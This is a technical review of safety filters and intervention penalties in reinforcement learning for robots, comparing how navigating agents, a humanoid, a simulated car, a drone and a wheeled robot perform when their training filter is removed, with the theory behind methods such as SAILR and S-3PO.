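The shortfall term, which starts with "min", measures how far the proposal misses the barrier condition and equals −0.4 here. The rest is the distance term, which is zero when the proposed and executed velocities are the same and approaches −1 as the difference between them grows. Here it is e^(−0.64) − 1, or −0.47, so the whole penalty is about −87 points.

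Unlike a penalty based only on the squared correction, the shortfall term does not become negligible for small excesses. A correction of 0.1 metres per second still incurs a penalty of about 14 points, 10 of them from the shortfall term.

These penalties are large compared with the agent's other rewards. The agent earns up to 20 points per step for moving towards the goal at full speed, 0.01 for each step it survives and 1 for reaching the goal. It loses 10 for running out of time and only 1 for hitting an obstacle or a wall. One correction of 0.4 metres per second is penalised as heavily as 87 collisions. Moving one metre per second faster towards the goal earns at most 20 points divided by the top speed, but loses at least 100 if it breaks the barrier condition. In any single step, breaking the condition therefore loses more reward than it gains unless the top speed is below 0.2 metres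 per second.

### What the proof covers

The barrier condition describes continuous motion, whereas a simulator moves the robot in steps of length Δt. Yang and colleagues prove that, for a robot that sets its own velocity and obeys the condition, the clearance after k steps satisfies

h(q_k) ≥ (1 − α · Δt)^k · h(q_0) − μ / (α · Δt)

where μ is the largest error that comes from treating h as a straight line during one step. Because μ shrinks faster than Δt, the last term vanishes as the steps get shorter. In the example above, with steps of a tenth of a second, the formula without the error term gives 0.8 · 0.3 = 0.240 metres. The actual clearance, 0.241, is slightly larger because the obstacle is round and the robot moves in a straight line past it.

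The proof assumes that h is smooth, but in the navigation study h is the clearance to the nearest obstacle or wall, which has a kink wherever two of them are equally close. The filter corrects for only one of them at a time, so in a narrow gap a correction away from one obstacle can push the robot towards another. The theorem also covers only robots that execute v_safe, so it doesn't apply after the filter is removed, when the trained policy executes its own proposals.

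### Four ways to train an agent

The agent had to cross a two-dimensional world to a goal without touching an obstacle or a wall. The simulator placed the agent, goal and obstacles at random, but always started the agent in a safe position. Yang and colleagues trained with PPO for 1,500 steps in 4,096 parallel environments. They compared training with both the filter and the penalty, only the penalty, only the filter, and neither. In penalty-only training, the agent executed its own proposed action, and the filter's correction served only to compute the penalty.

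The researchers then tested the agents in 1,000 random scenes. After training, the policy outputs its average command rather than a random sample, so the tests contain no exploration noise.

| Training | Success with the filter on | Success with the filter off |
|---|---|---|
| Filter and penalty | 99.0% | 92.7% |
| Filter only | 98.8% | 38.7% |
| Penalty only | Not tested | 91.9% |
| Neither | Not tested | 51.4% |

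With the filter on, the two filter-trained agents were almost equally successful, so a designer could not have told from those results that one of them depended on it. When the filter was removed, the filter-only agent's success rate fell by 60 percentage points. It also did worse than the agent trained with neither, just as the shield-trained snakes did worse than the snake trained without a shield.

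Action aliasing can explain this result. If the filter-only agent heads straight for its goal, the filter slides it around any obstacle in the way, so the agent has no reason to learn to steer. With the filter off, the same straight line ends in a collision. The agent that trained with neither ran into obstacles during training and lost points for it, but the penalty was only 1 point, while a single step towards the goal earned up to 20. The low penalty may be one reason why that agent succeeded in only about half of the scenes, and increasing it might produce a stronger baseline.

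### Which component makes the agent safe

The penalty accounts for nearly all the safety that remained after the filter was removed. Adding the penalty to ordinary training raised the success rate from 51.4% to 91.9%. Adding the filter as well raised it to 92.7%, a gain of eight scenes in 1,000. Random variation between test scenes alone gives this difference a standard error of about 1.2 percentage points, so the test does not show that training with the filter improved success after its removal. Adding the filter without the penalty lowered success by 12.7 points.

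A simplified calculation shows why the filter should make so little difference to a penalized agent. During training, PPO adds random noise to the policy's intended command, and the penalty applies to the noisy proposal. Suppose the goal lies directly behind the obstacle, the top speed is 1 metre per second and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.2. With the filter on, a slightly higher intended speed earns progress only when the proposal is below the barrier limit, and it costs at least 100 points per metre per second when the proposal is above it. If the agent considers one step at a time, the gains and costs balance when

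20 · (1 − p) = 100 · p

where p is the share of proposals over the limit. This gives p = 1/6, which means aiming about 0.19 metres per second below the limit. Without the filter, proposals over the limit earn progress too, so the balance is 20 = 100 · p, and the agent aims 0.17 metres per second below. Including the distance term increases both margins. When the noise disappears in the test, both agents keep their margin. An agent trained with only the filter has no such margin, since noise rewards it for aiming past the limit.

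Removing the filter from the agent trained with both the filter and the penalty raised its failure rate from 1.0% to 7.3%, so the penalty did not make the filter redundant. Yang and colleagues describe this agent as having internalized the safety constraint, which is fair in comparison with the filter-only agent. But failing one trip in 14 would not be acceptable anywhere a collision could hurt someone.

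The filter's benefit came during training. In the training curves, agents with the filter learned faster and avoided violations, while the penalty-only agent had to carry out its mistakes. This is valuable if the agent learns on a physical robot. All the training in this work, including the humanoid's, took place in simulation, so the filter saved computing time but had no hardware to protect.

### Random disturbances

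The combined training did better when the researchers disturbed the robot's motion. They added a random velocity d, with a standard deviation of 20% of the top speed, to the velocity the agent executed:

q_(k+1) = q_k + (v_k + d) · Δt

A second set of results comes from agents trained with this disturbance. With the filter off, the agent trained with both the filter and the penalty succeeded in 91.7% of scenes, 1 point lower than before, and the agent trained with only the penalty succeeded in 87.6%, 4.3 points lower. With the filter on, the agent trained with both still succeeded in 99.0%.

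The 4.1-point gap between the unfiltered agents is about three standard errors, too large to attribute to the choice of test scenes. It could still come from variation between training runs, since Yang and colleagues report a single rate for each configuration and no spread over repeated runs. If the gap is real, the filter may have helped by keeping the agent on course after a push. When a push sends a penalty-only agent into an obstacle, the attempt ends and the agent misses the practice it would have had in the rest of it.

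How much the disturbance matters depends on how often d changes, which the equation does not specify. If the simulator draws a new value at every step, the pushes mostly cancel, and over 100 steps at full speed the agent drifts by about 2% of the distance it travels. If d stays the same for a whole attempt, the drift is about 20%.

### What the success rate leaves out

In this experiment, success means reaching the goal and failure means colliding with an obstacle or a wall. The agent can also run out of time, which fits neither definition. If the 7.3% failure rate without the filter includes timeouts, the collision rate is lower. The 1.0% failure rate with the filter may also include timeouts. Some of these may come from robots that drove straight at the middle of an obstacle, where the filter stops them because they have no sideways velocity to preserve.

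This uncertainty matters because a penalty for approaching obstacles can leave an agent both overly cautious and unsafe. When Gadipudi and colleagues tested CBF-RL without its filter on teams of three acceleration-controlled robots, 23% to 67% of episodes had a collision, and in some scenes few robots reached their goals.

A success rate also counts brushing an obstacle the same as hitting it at full speed. The barrier shortfall would have shown how often and by how much the agent broke the barrier condition, even when it reached the goal, but the researchers did not report it for the unfiltered tests.

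### A robot that can always stop

The navigating agent is modeled as a single integrator, which means it sets its own velocity. Kim (2026) argues in *Is Your Safe Controller Actually Safe?* that safety results for such robots are weak evidence, because the robot can always avoid a fixed obstacle by setting its velocity to zero. Kim calls these systems passively safe.

Kim tested this with a crude filter that checked only whether the robot's next predicted position would be free of obstacles. In 100 random trials, a velocity-controlled robot had no collisions with this filter, while an acceleration-controlled robot, which has momentum, collided in 87% to 93% of trials, depending on its top speed. With a proper barrier filter, the acceleration-controlled robot had no collisions when the settings made it slow down early, but it collided in up to 82% of trials with looser settings.

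A passively safe robot also makes it easier to remove the filter. An unfiltered agent that drives too fast towards an obstacle at one step can stop or turn at the next, so it collides only if it repeats the mistake until contact. A robot with significant momentum can collide after a single late decision. The 92.7% success rate may therefore be optimistic for heavier or faster robots, because an unfiltered policy could correct fewer of its mistakes in time.

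Kim also tested a barrier penalty modelled on CBF-RL among moving obstacles, where stopping does not guarantee safety. The robot was again a single integrator. One policy trained with an ordinary crowd-navigation reward and the other with the same reward plus the penalty. Neither trained with a filter. Kim then ran each policy with and without a filter, which fills the two cells that Yang and colleagues left untested. With 20 obstacles and 500 episodes per setting, the results were:

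| Training reward | Success without filter | Collisions without filter | Success with filter | Collisions with filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 80.6% | 19.4% | 89.2% | 10.8% |
| Ordinary plus barrier penalty | 84.4% | 15.6% | 90.2% | 9.8% |

The penalty raised unfiltered success by 3.8 points, compared with 40.5 points in the study by Yang and colleagues. Kim's ordinary policy was already much better than theirs, so it had less room to improve. With 500 episodes, the standard error of the difference is about 2.4 points, so the improvement could be chance. Switching on a filter at test time helped the ordinary policy more than training with the penalty did, by 8.6 points.

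The filtered policies still collided in about a tenth of episodes. Kim attributes this partly to the simulation's discrete steps and partly to the conditions for different obstacles, which can conflict when the robot's speed is limited. A moving obstacle can also close in on a robot that stands still. Kim calls the penalty "safety-informed" rather than "safety-critical" because an agent can accept a penalty in exchange for other rewards, whereas a filter removes unsafe actions.

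### The humanoid robot

Yang and colleagues then trained policies for Unitree's G1 humanoid robot. A humanoid has too many joints and moves in too complicated a way for a simple barrier function, so they wrote each barrier for a simplified model of the robot. The policy set target positions for the 12 leg joints 50 times a second. They trained it in simulation and ran it on the physical robot without a filter or further training.

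For obstacle avoidance, the simplified robot is a disc moving over the floor, with the same distance barrier as the navigating agent. An operator or another program commands a walking velocity, and the policy has to deviate from it when following it would lead into an obstacle. On the physical robot, a depth camera located the obstacles, and software approximated them as cylinders. Without the filter, the robot no longer had to calculate corrections, but the policy still needed the obstacles' locations. The agents in partly observable grid worlds similarly depended on their list of possible states.

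When the robot climbs stairs, the toe of its swinging foot can catch on the riser, the vertical face of the next step. The barrier is the horizontal distance from the foot to a plane at that riser, and the filter limits how fast the foot may approach the plane. The robot's Jacobian matrix converts joint velocities into foot velocities.

The stair policy used no camera and relied on proprioception, meaning readings of the robot's own joints and movement. During training, however, the simulator gave the filter and the penalty the exact position of each riser. The critic, which is not needed after training, also received a 1 by 1.5 metre height map of the ground. The penalty therefore let the policy learn from information it would not have at deployment. The filter could not have run on the robot in this form, because the robot did not measure where the next riser was, so removing it was necessary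 as well as more efficient.

| Test on the physical robot | Policy trained with the filter and penalty | Policy trained without them |
|---|---|---|
| Obstacles, with commands that led into them | Walked around them | Not reported |
| Pallet stairs, 0.14 m high | Climbed them | Not reported |
| High indoor stairs, 0.3 m high | Climbed up and down | Caught its feet on the riser and stumbled |
| Outdoor concrete stairs, 0.14 m and 0.15 m high | Climbed them | Not reported |

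The researchers also plotted the barrier value and the robot's actual and commanded velocities during the obstacle test. As the robot neared an obstacle, it slowed and turned away from the commanded direction, even though no filter was active.

These tests show that a policy trained this way can complete the tasks, but the researchers did not report how many attempts they made or how many failed, so the violation rate is unknown. The only direct comparison was on the 0.3-metre stairs, between a policy trained with the filter and the penalty and one trained without the CBF changes. The stair training also adjusted the foot-lifting reward to the height of the next step and added a penalty for force on the swinging foot. If the comparison policy lacked those changes too, their absence may account for part of its failure.

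The tests did not include a humanoid trained with only the filter or only the penalty, or the same policy with its filter on. They therefore cannot show how much the robot still relied on its filter or which part of the training enabled it to climb. In the navigation study, the penalty accounted for most of the difference between training with both and training with neither. Whether the same holds for a walking robot is an open question.

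*HULK* (Dang, Flores Alvarez and colleagues, 2026) used the same approach to train a G1 to carry heavy loads. Its barrier was based on the capture point, the place where the robot would have to step to come to a stop, and applied only while a "teacher" policy was being trained to resist forces at the wrists. In simulation, this teacher scored 35.7% lower (better) on a combined balance measure than a policy trained with guidance from a predictive model alone. With a 10-kilogram load on each arm, it also followed forward and sideways speed commands more accurately than the other controllers compared.

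The policy that runs on the robot learned by imitating this teacher and a second one, which had learned to walk while holding large objects against its body. Imitation adds a step between the filter and the robot's behaviour, because the final policy copies a teacher that had learned to act without the filter.

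## Filters for cars, drones and ground robots

In the CBF-RL navigation study, every penalized agent trained with the same penalty weight, and the test scenes resembled the training scenes. Three smaller projects, using a simulated car, a drone and a wheeled robot, varied the surroundings, the penalty size and how the filter was withdrawn. All three ran filter-trained policies with the filter off, but only the car project published collision rates.

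### A steering filter for a simulated car

In *ShieldNN*, a car drives along a curved road in the CARLA simulator, past stationary pedestrians at random positions. The filter keeps the car at least a certain distance from each pedestrian, and that distance depends on the car's heading:

r_min(ξ) = 4 / (0.48 · cos(ξ/2) + 0.52)

The minimum distance is 4 metres when the car points directly away from the pedestrian (ξ = 0) and 7.7 metres when it points straight at them (ξ = 180 degrees). The filter corrects only the steering and leaves the throttle to the policy. Its guarantee holds for a simplified car with one front and one rear wheel, so the simulated four-wheeled car can still occasionally hit someone.

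The researchers trained three agents with PPO and the same rewards. Reaching the end of the road earned 100 points. The episode ended with a 100-point penalty if the agent hit a pedestrian or the side of the road, drove too fast or almost stopped. Smaller rewards at each step favoured a steady speed, a central position and distance from the nearest pedestrian. Agent 1 trained on an empty road without the filter, Agent 2 trained with pedestrians but no filter, and Agent 3 trained with both.

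Agent 3 lost no points for interventions, so this was filter-only training. Like Agent 2, it lost 100 points for a collision, but with the filter it collided only three times during training. Agent 2's collision rate fell from 80% to 47% of episodes. The paper gives the length of training as both 6,000 and 60,000 episodes. Even at 6,000, Agent 2 would have had at least about 2,800 collisions.

The table shows the share of 200 test episodes in which the car hit a pedestrian, with the average share of the road it completed in brackets. In the shifted scenes, the researchers moved each pedestrian by a random amount, typically a metre or two.

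| Agent | Training scene, filter off | Training scene, filter on | Shifted scene, filter off | Shifted scene, filter on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: no pedestrians, no filter | 99.5% (7.6%) | 0.5% (98.8%) | 79.5% (27.5%) | 0.5% (98.7%) |
| 2: pedestrians, no filter | 8.5% (94.8%) | 0% (100%) | 34% (71.9%) | 0% (100%) |
| 3: pedestrians and filter | 44% (62.4%) | 0% (100%) | 60% (50.0%) | 0% (100%) |

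Agents 2 and 3 performed equally well with the filter on. With it off, Agent 3 hit a pedestrian in 88 of the 200 episodes and Agent 2 in 17. As in Snake and the CBF-RL navigation study, filtered training without a penalty produced a more dangerous policy than ordinary training. Agent 3 had still learned something about pedestrians, since Agent 1, which trained without them, hit one in 199 episodes. Agent 3 may have learned this from the small reward for keeping a distance, which the filter does not interfere with. Only one agent was trained per condition, so some of the gap could be luck in training.

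The shift made the scenes easier for a driver who ignores pedestrians, and Agent 1 hit fewer of them because some had moved out of its path. Agents 2 and 3 did worse, so what they had learned about avoiding pedestrians fitted the old positions better than the new ones. Agent 2's collision rate quadrupled, and its advantage over Agent 3 shrank from fivefold to less than twofold. Its margins had probably been thin from the start. In the unfiltered tests, the agents' closest approach to a pedestrian averaged near 2.3 metres, the distance at which a collision becomes possible, so moving a pedestrian by a metre can turn a near miss into a collision.

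The filter worked equally well in both scenes because it calculates each correction from the pedestrian's current position, which the simulator supplied exactly. A real car would have to estimate that position from sensor data.

The safety rule covered pedestrians but not the curb, so the filter replaced some pedestrian collisions with curb collisions. By the end of training, Agent 2 hit the curb in 8% of episodes and Agent 3 in 30%, because steering away from a pedestrian often means steering towards the side of the road.

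### A drone behind a predictive filter

Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues trained PPO policies to fly a simulated Crazyflie, a palm-sized quadrotor, along a figure-eight in five seconds. Fifty times a second, their filter searches for a sequence of 20 commands whose first command is as close as possible to the one the policy proposed. The sequence must keep the drone within its limits on position, speed and tilt, even if the filter's model of the drone is wrong by up to a measured amount. It must also end in a region where a simple backup controller can keep the drone safe indefinitely. The drone executes only the first command before the filter searches again.

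The researchers made three changes to ordinary training:

- **Filtering actions.** The drone executes the filter's command, but PPO learns as if the policy's own proposal had produced the result. This permits action aliasing.
- **Penalizing corrections.** At each step, the agent loses the squared size of the correction times a penalty weight α.
- **Resetting to safe states.** Before each episode, the program draws a random starting state and checks whether the filter can find a safe plan from it. If not, the program draws another. Without this check, a drone could start within its limits but be moving too fast to stay there.

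Safe resets matter because a filter cannot protect a drone that starts in a state where breaking the limits is unavoidable. In *Improving Safety Filter Integration for Enhanced Reinforcement Learning in Robotics*, Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig tabulate all eight combinations of the changes. Ordinary training broke the limits on 82.8% of steps. Filtering alone reduced this to 8.3%, and adding safe resets reduced it to 0.23%. The remaining violations occurred because the researchers had softened the limits so that the filter could always find a plan.

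The researchers warn that agents can come to depend on the filter, and they suggest the correction penalty as a remedy. Hamilton and colleagues had left to future work how the penalty's size affects this dependence. The drone researchers tested four penalty weights with the filter on and off, which gives an answer for one task. The filter-trained agents in this comparison used all three changes, while the ordinary agents used none and lost β points for each step that broke a limit.

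| Training | Return with filter | Return without filter |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, β = 0 | 200.2 ± 17.1 | 222.1 ± 13.7 |
| Ordinary, β = 0.01 | 208.3 ± 15.5 | 229.0 ± 10.1 |
| Ordinary, β = 0.1 | 210.3 ± 14.4 | 222.2 ± 10.9 |
| Ordinary, β = 1 | 199.1 ± 15.6 | 206.8 ± 14.6 |
| Filter-trained, α = 0.1 | 212.6 ± 13.8 | 11.2 ± 15.7 |
| Filter-trained, α = 1 | 214.1 ± 14.0 | 31.2 ± 44.8 |
| Filter-trained, α = 10 | 210.7 ± 14.0 | 210.7 ± 50.0 |
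| Filter-trained, α = 100 | 202.4 ± 13.4 | 202.3 ± 19.1 |

The return measures how closely the drone followed the figure-eight, with a maximum of 250. At each step the drone earns e^(−2d²), where d is its distance in metres from where it should be. The agent with the smallest penalty earned 11.2, the same as a drone that stayed about 1.2 metres away throughout, so it could hardly fly the course on its own.

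A penalty weight of 1 gave the best return with the filter on and one of the worst with it off. A designer who tuned the penalty on filtered flights would have chosen it. A weight of 10 restored the average return, but the spread between flights grew from 14 to 50. Since no flight can score more than 250, a spread that wide means some flights scored far below the average. A weight of 100 made the unfiltered flights more consistent but lowered the filtered return by about 5% from its best value.

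The weights have to be this large because squaring makes the penalty for small corrections tiny. A step earns at most one point, and a correction of 0.1 incurs a penalty that large only with α = 100.

A drone can earn a high return while flying unsafely, because the researchers set the position limits 5% tighter than the figure-eight, so a drone that follows the path exactly breaks them. This is probably why the ordinary agents scored higher with the filter off. Without the filter, every policy broke the limits, including those with the largest penalties, although larger penalties led to fewer violations. The researchers show the violation counts only as a plot. They advise against removing the filter, even if corrections were penalized during training.

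The researchers also flew a physical Crazyflie, five times for each of five policies, but report returns only with the filter on. Some of the ordinary policies flew it unfiltered, and they used data from those flights to build the filter's model.

### A ground robot whose filter fades away

Guerrier, Soma and colleagues (2025), in *Guided by Guardrails*, trained a wheeled robot to reach a goal in a square arena 1.5 metres wide with one obstacle. The start, goal and obstacle moved at random between episodes. The robot drove at a fixed 0.2 metres per second, and the policy controlled only its turning. The robot earned 10 points for reaching the goal and lost 10 for a collision. A collision did not end the episode, so a robot that stayed in the obstacle kept losing points. The researchers consider this closer to real damage than an immediate restart.

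The barrier filter acted only within 0.45 metres of the obstacle's centre, where it could change the robot's turning and also slow it down. The researchers compared four kinds of training, all with SAC and five million steps:

| Training | Command executed in training | Result without the filter |
|---|---|---|
| Plain SAC | The policy's | Did not reach the goal and sometimes hit the obstacle |
| CBF Filter | The filter's, near the obstacle | Reached the goal but drove through the obstacle |
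| CBF Reward | The policy's, with a penalty for differing from the filter's | Did not learn either part of the task |
| CBF Decay | A mixture that shifted from the filter's to the policy's | Reached the goal and avoided the obstacle |

Guerrier and colleagues trained each method ten times and ran 15 test episodes at each evaluation. They report reward curves and plotted paths but no collision rates, so their results can't be compared directly with the car's.

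CBF Filter also trained its agent only with the filter on. The critic assigned high positive values to positions inside the obstacle when the robot faced it. Training never exposed the critic to the losses there, because the filter always turned the robot aside.

Switching off this filter also removed the robot's only means of slowing down. At 0.2 metres per second and its maximum turning rate of 0.7 radians per second, the robot turns in a circle of radius R = 0.29 metres. If it heads straight for the obstacle's centre and starts to turn at distance d, its closest approach is

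√(d² + R²) − R

The robot and the obstacle each have a radius of 0.2 metres, so they touch when their centres are 0.4 metres apart. A turn that starts at d = 0.45 brings the robot within 0.25 metres, which is a collision. To avoid this, the robot would have to start turning at about 0.62 metres, before the filter ever acted in training. So copying the filter's steering when it intervened would not be enough to make this robot safe.

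CBF Decay gave the agent experience of those earlier decisions. Near the obstacle, the robot executed

a = β · a_filter + (1 − β) · a_policy

where β fell steadily to zero over training. (The paper gives its starting value as 0, but the method works as described only if it starts at 1.) The agent first learned to reach the goal. After a million steps, its critic looked almost the same as that of the CBF Filter agent. It then learned to avoid the obstacle as its own commands gained influence, and by the end of training it received the maximum reward without the filter.

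This is a continuous version of the gradual withdrawal that worked best in the partly observable grid worlds, but it loses the safety guarantee earlier. A barrier filter moves an unsafe command only to the edge of the safe set, so once β drops below 1, mixing in the original command puts the result slightly outside the set at every intervention. That is acceptable in simulation, where all of this training took place.

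Guerrier and colleagues then ran one policy per method, without the filter, on a physical four-wheeled robot from ten starting points facing the obstacle. The paths closely matched the simulated ones. The CBF Filter policy again drove through the obstacle, while the CBF Decay policy reached the goal. The researchers add that the CBF Decay policy had learned to recover from collisions and continue to the goal, so it did not always avoid the obstacle.

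### Penalty size and changed surroundings

The CBF Reward agent's failure seems to contradict the CBF-RL navigation study, where a penalty without a filter worked well. The agent's penalty was small. It was the unweighted size of the deviation, at most about 1.6 points per step, compared with 10 for each step in collision. But a larger weight might not have helped, because plain SAC also failed to find the goal. The robot earned nothing until it arrived, and on the way it could get stuck in a region where it lost points continually. The navigating agent and the drone earned points for progress or accuracy at every step, so they could learn the task while the penalty shaped how they did it. In a task with a single distant reward, the agent may need the filter to reach the goal at all, and fading the filter out then serves the same purpose as a penalty in other tasks.

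For the drone, the useful range of penalty weights began between 1 and 10, but the returns measured with the filter on did not show where. The right weight also depends on the units of the commands and on the reward, so a value from one robot cannot simply be reused on another.

The evidence on changed surroundings comes almost entirely from the car. Guerrier and colleagues' robot moved from simulation to a real floor, but the arena and the task stayed the same. The drone's unfiltered tests all used the figure-eight from training. ShieldNN changed the obstacles' positions but had no intervention penalty. None of these three projects therefore tested whether a heavily penalized policy stays safe when its surroundings change. Agent 2's result is a reason for caution, because a shift of a metre or two quadrupled its collision rate. It had learned about pedestrians from thousands of collisions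 in the simulator, which are more direct evidence of danger than any penalty for corrections.

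## Interventions counted as failures during training

For the drone, researchers had to try several penalty weights and then switch the filter off to see which one worked. Two other methods aim for a policy that never triggers the filter, which would make the filter unnecessary. Wagener, Boots and Cheng (2021), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention*, introduced SAILR, which ends the learner's episode at the first intervention, and proved an upper limit on the resulting policy's violations without the filter. Li, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Learn With Imagination*, introduced S-3PO, which estimates how dangerous each blocked action would have been and trains the policy to reduce that estimate to zero.

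### When SAILR intervenes

SAILR needs a backup policy μ that is safe from the usual starting points, such as braking until the robot stands still. The backup does not have to be any good at the task. Let risk(s, a) be the estimated probability of a violation if the agent takes action a in state s and the backup policy acts from the next step onwards. (Later violations count for less, because a violation t steps ahead has the weight γ^t.) The filter blocks the action if

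risk(s, a) − risk(s, μ) > η

where risk(s, μ) is the risk if the backup policy acts immediately and η is a threshold. The backup policy then takes over.

Comparing the two risks matters in states where the backup policy cannot help. Suppose both the proposed action and the backup have a 60% risk. A filter with a fixed limit of 10% would block the action without reducing the risk, while SAILR would let the agent continue. SAILR's rule also always permits at least one action, because the least risky action in a state is never riskier than the backup's choice.

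### The end of the episode

The agent trains in a substitute problem that matches the real one until the policy first proposes an action that the shield blocks. The agent then receives a reward of −1 and its episode ends. In the real environment, the backup policy steers the robot to safety, but the agent gets no data from those steps. Any standard reinforcement learning algorithm can train on the substitute problem.

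The agent therefore loses far more than one point from an intervention. With rewards of up to 1 per step and γ = 0.99, forfeiting the rest of a long episode can lose it almost 100 points. In Snake, by contrast, the agent lost 100 points for each blocked corridor but kept playing.

Wagener and colleagues assume that rewards are never negative, and their method depends on this. If each step instead gave a reward of −1, an agent with 50 steps to go would lose about 40 discounted points by continuing but only 1 by triggering the filter, which ends the episode. A fall also ends the episode in Hamilton and colleagues' pendulum task, where they added 5 points to the reward for each step so that the agent had no reason to fall early.

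### The theorem and its proof

Suppose training produces a policy whose return in the substitute problem is within ε of the best possible. Wagener and colleagues prove that its risk without the filter satisfies

risk(π) ≤ risk(start, μ) + (σ + η) / (1 − γ) + ε

The first term is the estimated risk of running the backup policy from the start. The number σ measures how far too low the risk estimates can be. For any action, the estimate plus σ must be at least as large as the risk expected one step later. The last term accounts for imperfect training.

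The proof begins with all the unfiltered runs that end in a violation. In some of them, the policy took an action that the filter would have blocked. In the rest it never did, and the filtered policy is at least as likely to produce the same run. It follows that

P(violation without filter) ≤ P(violation with filter) + P(at least one blocked proposal)

If a trained policy is within ε of the best, its discounted probability of triggering the filter is at most ε. Replacing a blocked action with a permitted one avoids the one-point penalty and lets the episode continue, so the policy can lose no more than ε points to interventions. With a penalty of R instead of 1, the limit is ε/R.

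The remaining step bounds the risk with the filter on. Each executed action adds at most η to the risk, and errors in the estimates add at most σ. Summing these discounted amounts over all future steps gives the factor 1/(1 − γ).

The inequality about blocked proposals holds for SAILR and any other filter that leaves permitted actions unchanged. If a policy has no violations with its filter on and triggers the filter in 3% of episodes, at most 3% of its episodes without the filter can contain a violation. The share of steps with an intervention does not provide this limit. The inequality also deals with the coverage gap, because filtered and unfiltered runs pass through the same states until the first blocked proposal.

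### How demanding the conditions are

With γ = 0.99, a backup policy with a 1% risk from the start, perfect estimates, η = 0 and ε = 0.05, the theorem limits the unfiltered risk to 6%. But ε is a difference in total return, which can reach 100 points. A policy that earns 99.5 of 100 possible points has ε = 0.5, which raises the limit to 51%.

Small errors in the risk estimates have a similar effect. Wagener and colleagues show that if otherwise perfect estimates are off by up to 0.001, σ can be as large as 0.00199, which adds about 0.2 to the limit. In their experiments, they set η to 0.08 for one filter and 0.2 for another. With γ = 0.99, these values put the limit at no less than 8 and 20, far above 1, the highest possible probability. The theorem gives a reason to expect the method to work, but it doesn't guarantee the safety of those particular policies.

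The theorem makes weaker assumptions about the environment and the backup policy. The backup policy has to be safe only from the starting states, and a safety violation must be permanent, with no reward afterwards.

A second part of the theorem limits the loss of performance. Compared with any other policy π*, the trained policy's return is lower by at most

2 / (1 − γ) · P(π* triggers the filter) + ε

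If the best acceptable policy has a 5% chance of triggering the filter, the trained policy could earn up to 10 fewer points out of 100, even with perfect training. A filter that intervenes too readily therefore makes a SAILR policy worse at its task but not less safe.

### Two filters for a running robot

Wagener and colleagues tested SAILR on two simulated tasks. In one, a point-shaped robot was rewarded for circling quickly along a path that lay partly outside its permitted area. In the other, a "half-cheetah", a flat two-legged runner, was rewarded for speed but had to keep one part of its body between two heights. They trained ten agents per method on the first task and eight on the second. The rival methods limited expected violations during training, but their agents had to commit some violations to learn from them.

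On the point task, all three versions of SAILR had higher returns, fewer training violations and safer unfiltered policies than the methods they were compared with. On the half-cheetah, SAILR had fewer training violations by orders of magnitude, and its unfiltered policies performed about as well as those of CPO, which constrains every policy update. The paper gives these results only as curves. It doesn't include an agent trained with the filter but no penalty, so the experiments don't separate the effect of ending the episode from that of the filter.

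The half-cheetah had two kinds of filter, one using a planner that looked 16 steps ahead and the other predicting the height only one step ahead. Training with the one-step filter produced no violations, but the resulting policies were consistently unsafe without it. Policies trained with the planner were consistently safe.

The researchers' likely explanation is that the one-step filter sometimes intervenes when no safe action is left. They illustrate the problem with a small example. An agent can earn 1 point by entering a state whose only exit leads to disaster, or earn nothing by going elsewhere. If the filter intervenes only at the exit, entering is worth

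1 − 0.99 · 1 = 0.01

which is more than nothing, so the best policy in training enters every time. Without the filter, it always ends in disaster. A larger penalty would solve this case. But if the path to the exit took 500 steps, discounting would shrink the penalty so much that it would have to exceed 152 points. SAILR's own rule avoids the problem by blocking the entrance, where the backup policy still has a safe alternative. A worst-case shield that keeps the agent in its winning region does the same.

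The experiments with different penalties fit this explanation. With the planner, any penalty above zero made the unfiltered policy safe, while the one-step filter needed a fairly large penalty. With both filters, larger penalties made the unfiltered policies safer but lowered their returns.

Each training run with the planner took 24 hours on a 64-core server, and a robot could hardly carry that much computing power.

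SAILR was sensitive to errors in the model. In one test on the point task, the filter's model gave the robot half its true mass and so overestimated its braking. From the top speed of 2, the model predicted a stopping distance of 1, while the real distance is 2. The main experiments used a safety margin to compensate, with the estimated risk starting to rise before the robot reached the edge of the permitted area. Without this margin, the wrong model led to many more training violations and to less safe policies with lower returns.

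### The imaginary cost

S-3PO also corrects every unsafe action during training, but it measures the danger of the blocked action instead of ending the episode. Its filter uses a safety index φ, which rises as the robot gets closer to an obstacle and as it approaches faster. In a simple form,

φ = 0.5 − d + v

where d is the distance in metres and v is the approach speed in metres per second, multiplied by one second. The filter looks for the command nearest to the proposed one that keeps φ at or below zero at the next step, or lowers φ if it is already positive. It finds this command by trying out candidates in a simulator, so the designer does not need equations of motion.

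The imaginary cost of a step is

Δφ = φ(next state under the proposed action) − φ(next state under the executed action)

Suppose the proposed command would leave the robot 1.1 metres from the obstacle and approaching at 0.8 metres per second, which gives φ = 0.2. The filter's command would leave it at the same distance, to the nearest centimetre, but approaching at 0.6 metres per second, which gives φ = 0. The imaginary cost is 0.2, although the robot would not necessarily have hit anything at that step.

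Li and colleagues require the largest imaginary cost in an episode to be zero on average. To track it, the algorithm records only the increases in the running maximum. If the costs in an episode are 0, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.3, the increases are 0, 0.2, 0 and 0.1, which add up to the maximum of 0.3. Each update raises the expected reward as much as possible while keeping the predicted maximum within the limit and the new policy close to the old one. If no update satisfies these conditions, the algorithm prioritizes lowering the cost. The designer does not have to choose a penalty weight.

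Every intervention has a positive imaginary cost, because the blocked action violates the filter's limit and its replacement does not. A policy that fully satisfies the constraint therefore never triggers the filter, which is also SAILR's goal. The size of the cost matters only before the policy reaches that point, when the learner uses it to identify the worst interventions.

Li and colleagues prove that each updated policy keeps the robot in the safe set "in expectation", which does not rule out individual violations. They assume an exact simulator, very short time steps and at most one dangerous obstacle at a time.

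### S-3PO with the filter on and off

The researchers tested S-3PO on nine simulated navigation tasks. In six, a point-shaped robot had to reach a goal among one, four or eight hazards (circles it could enter but should not) or pillars (solid obstacles). In the other three, a swimming, four-legged or walking robot faced a single hazard. After each stage of training, they ran the policy for 10,000 steps without the filter. The table gives the average cost per episode in these tests at the end of training. The cost is the total charged for violations during an episode, not the share of episodes with a violation.

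| Task | Plain TRPO | Violation penalty | SCPO | Filter only | S-3PO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point, 1 hazard | 0.508 | 0.598 | 0.033 | 0 | 0 |
| Point, 4 hazards | 0.262 | 0.211 | 0.052 | 0.071 | 0 |
| Point, 8 hazards | 0.521 | 0.512 | 0.070 | 0.087 | 0.171 |
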